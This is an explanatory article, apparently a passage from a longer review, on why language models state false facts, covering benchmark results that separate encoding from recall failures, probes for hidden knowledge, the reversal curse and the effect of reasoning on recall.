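Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other details that had only one possible answer given the preceding text but were not easy to guess from it. It then wrote several questions about each fact and used Google Search to check that each question had only one answer. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions failed this check, which left 2,150 facts. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

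The test for whether a model has stored a fact uses two tasks. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia text that leads up to the missing detail. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence. Both tasks keep the preceding text because a model should reproduce a fact most easily in the setting where it learned it. The model tries each task eight times without reasoning first, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the graded answers to either task are correct.

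The model then gets four questions without the text. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. Each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. The model "knows" the fact only if more than half of its graded answers to each of the four questions are correct. Calderon and colleagues ran the questions both with and without reasoning before the answer. They left refusals and partly correct answers out of the grading, so a failure almost always means the model gave false answers. But the instructions told the model only to answer, which encourages guessing.

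Each fact falls into one of five profiles for each model:

- Direct recall: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it without reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: the fact is encoded, but the model knows it only after reasoning.
- Recall failure: the fact is encoded, but the model doesn't know it even after reasoning.
- Encoding failure: the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- Inference without encoding: the fact is not encoded, but the model gets it right after reasoning, perhaps by working it out or guessing.

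The table gives each profile's share of the facts for seven of the models. The last column covers the facts that a model failed on even with reasoning, and shows how many of them were encoded. The full study graded more than 4 million responses.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding | Failures on encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
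| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% | 13% |

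GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without reasoning, encoded facts made up an even larger share of the failures: 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, 88% for GPT-5 and 82% for GPT-5.2.

### What a floor could cover

If a model can reproduce a fact that is hard to guess, the fact was almost certainly in its training data. Lower bounds based on missing mass therefore do not explain errors on encoded facts, which make up most of the strongest models' errors on this benchmark.

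Facts missing from the training data explain at most the other failures. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. If Google trained these models on much the same text, most of the smallest model's encoding failures concern facts that were in its training text but that it didn't store. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so the floor should be close to zero for every model in the table, as it was for the *HalluLens* questions.

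Calderon and colleagues wanted to study recall, so they chose facts that even small models were likely to have encoded. The benchmark would therefore not include a birthday that appears in a single obituary, which limits what the study can show about missing facts in general. The researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia's facts are relatively prominent and that the results may not carry over to other text.

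Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed. The gap in recall is much wider than the gap in encoding, so this model's difficulty with obscure Wikipedia facts lies mainly in recall. But facts on rarely viewed pages are not necessarily singletons, because other sites copy Wikipedia and the sources a page cites may also contain them.

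The share of errors that come from missing facts depends as heavily on the mix of questions as the floor did. Suppose a model is wrong on every fact missing from its training data and on a quarter of the facts the data contain. If 2% of the questions concern missing facts, those questions account for 8% of the errors. At 20% they account for half of the errors, and at 50% they account for 80%. Calderon and colleagues measured recall on a mix close to the first, but nobody knows the mix in SimpleQA or in the questions users ask a deployed assistant.

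### A strict definition of knowing

The test for knowing a fact is harder than the test for encoding it. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model passed each question for 90% of the facts, and its failures were independent, only 66% of the facts would count as known. The share of recall failures is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on an ordinary question.

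The main finding also holds under a more lenient count. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. If it failed on all the facts it had not encoded, about three-quarters of its failures on direct questions still concerned encoded facts.

A model could also pass the encoding test by guessing. If it picked at random from ten plausible names each time, it would get five or more of eight answers right only about once in 2,300 tries. But a model that settles on one name and repeats it would pass one time in ten. The preceding text can also narrow the choice. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of the facts, so the text can't reveal most of the answers, although a larger model may infer more from it. Calderon and colleagues also found that encoding in the strongest models stayed near saturation when they raised the threshold from half of the answers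 to 99%, which requires all eight to be correct.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Other researchers draw the same distinction in different ways. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated errors on facts a model lacks from errors on facts it holds, and found the second type across all the models and datasets they tested. *HACK* (2025) also considers how certain the model is. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) isolates the most troublesome combination by checking that the model knows the answer, gives a wrong one to a particular prompt, and does so with certainty above a set threshold. The consistency check described earlier would miss many such errors.

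Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how many errors disappear when a question is asked differently. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. At least one variation produced the correct answer for 62% of the questions that the models had first got wrong, and no variation did for another 36%. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of questions that they always got wrong without ever expressing uncertainty fell to 4%, and they expressed uncertainty at least once on 32% of the questions. The models could therefore have declined many of the questions that they never answered correctly.

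The 62% probably overstates how much the models know, because a question counts if just one of its 30 rewordings gets a correct answer. For the typical question that counted, Llama answered 13% of the rewordings correctly and Gemma 17%. A model that picked at random from eight plausible answers would be right 12.5% of the time and would have a 98% chance of at least one correct answer in 30 attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings added no information, but that doesn't rule out luck. The majority rule that Calderon and colleagues use would exclude most of these cases.

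The two studies seem to disagree about whether wording itself matters. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational questions in 104 tests and found no significant difference. Both results can be true if rewording changes which questions a model answers correctly but not how many.

### Signals inside the model

If a model stores a fact but misstates it, some trace of the fact should be visible in its internal computations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such traces in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and ranked them by the model's outputs, such as the probability it gave each answer or whether it labeled the answer true. They also ranked the answers with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's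 internal activations for other questions.

The study measures knowledge as the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one ranks higher. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best ranking based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

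For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Some of these cases could be chance, since a random ranking puts the true answer above nine wrong ones one time in ten. The probe's average advantage over rankings based on the model's outputs is stronger evidence, because it held against every such ranking, for all three models and all four types of fact.

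Hidden knowledge explained only a small part of these models' errors, however. The models' usual method of answering was right on 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the true answer to the samples where it was missing raised it to 32.0%. The full gain corrects about 14% of the original errors. A better probe might find more, but for small models and obscure facts, much of the problem seems to be that the model never stored the answer. That fits the encoding failures of the smaller Gemma 3 models.

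A simpler approach is to ask the model whether a statement is true. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write 26,803 true sentences and alter one detail in each to make it false. GPT-3.5 Turbo spotted 21.9% of its own false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. Llama 3.1 70B spotted 52.4% and 68.5% respectively. Models were better at detecting errors about more popular facts. But the models made these errors deliberately, so the errors may not resemble spontaneous ones. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the altered detail and had the model fill the gap, it chose the same false detail only 3.17% of the time, against 0.775% by chance.

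### Reversed questions

A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters almost never answered reverse questions correctly after further training on the forward statements alone. Changing the training data raised its success rate to 50%.

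The gap is much smaller in large commercial models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. This may be partly because ordinary text often states a fact in both orders. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. *RECALL* (2025), whose experiments began with a small model, reports that repeated patterns in training text can also let a model work backwards from a later word to an earlier one.

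It is less clear whether a reverse failure is a failure of recall. Calderon and colleagues argue that it is, because when the models chose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. But a model that stores only the forward fact could also pick the right option, by checking for each band whether Paterson was its bassist. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models with methods that reduce the reversal curse and found internal representations consistent with a separate entry for each direction. Reverse accuracy also required training in which the model had to predict the first-named entity. On this account, a model that fails a reverse question may have no entry for that direction to recall.

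The missing-mass floor doesn't cover the error in either case. The 2025 theorem assumes that the correct answer to each question is drawn independently, but the name of Bob's wife follows from a statement in the training data and the meaning of "husband". It therefore isn't an arbitrary fact, and a failure to infer it counts toward the excess above the floor. Counting questions mechanically could inflate the estimate of the floor, because a reverse question would look like a missing fact if the training data answered only the forward one.

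### What reasoning recovers

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points on facts from rarely viewed pages and by 11.3 points on facts from popular pages. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

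The questions need no chain of deduction, so it isn't obvious why reasoning helps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. The first is that writing extra tokens gives a model more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions about single facts such as a book's author. Writing the sentence once helped less, and on SimpleQA very long filler reduced the benefit.

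Filler contains no information, so the additional correct answers must have come from what the model had already stored. This is some of the cleanest evidence that errors can occur even when no data is missing, and it doesn't require a definition of encoding.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. But the model can also invent related facts. Reasoning that contained an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer, and favouring reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

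Reasoning doesn't help every model equally. When Calderon and colleagues told the Gemma 3 models to think step by step, those with at least 4 billion parameters were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. More varied guessing would produce this pattern. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions and concluded that by default they don't use their best reasoning for recall, though reinforcement learning can improve it.

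Training on reasoning may also create new errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that up to 55% of the sentences in reasoning that led to a correct answer were hallucinated. The models had memorised such sentences strongly enough to prefer them to abstaining. These falsehoods come from the models' own output during post-training, so the singleton rate of the pretraining data can't measure them.
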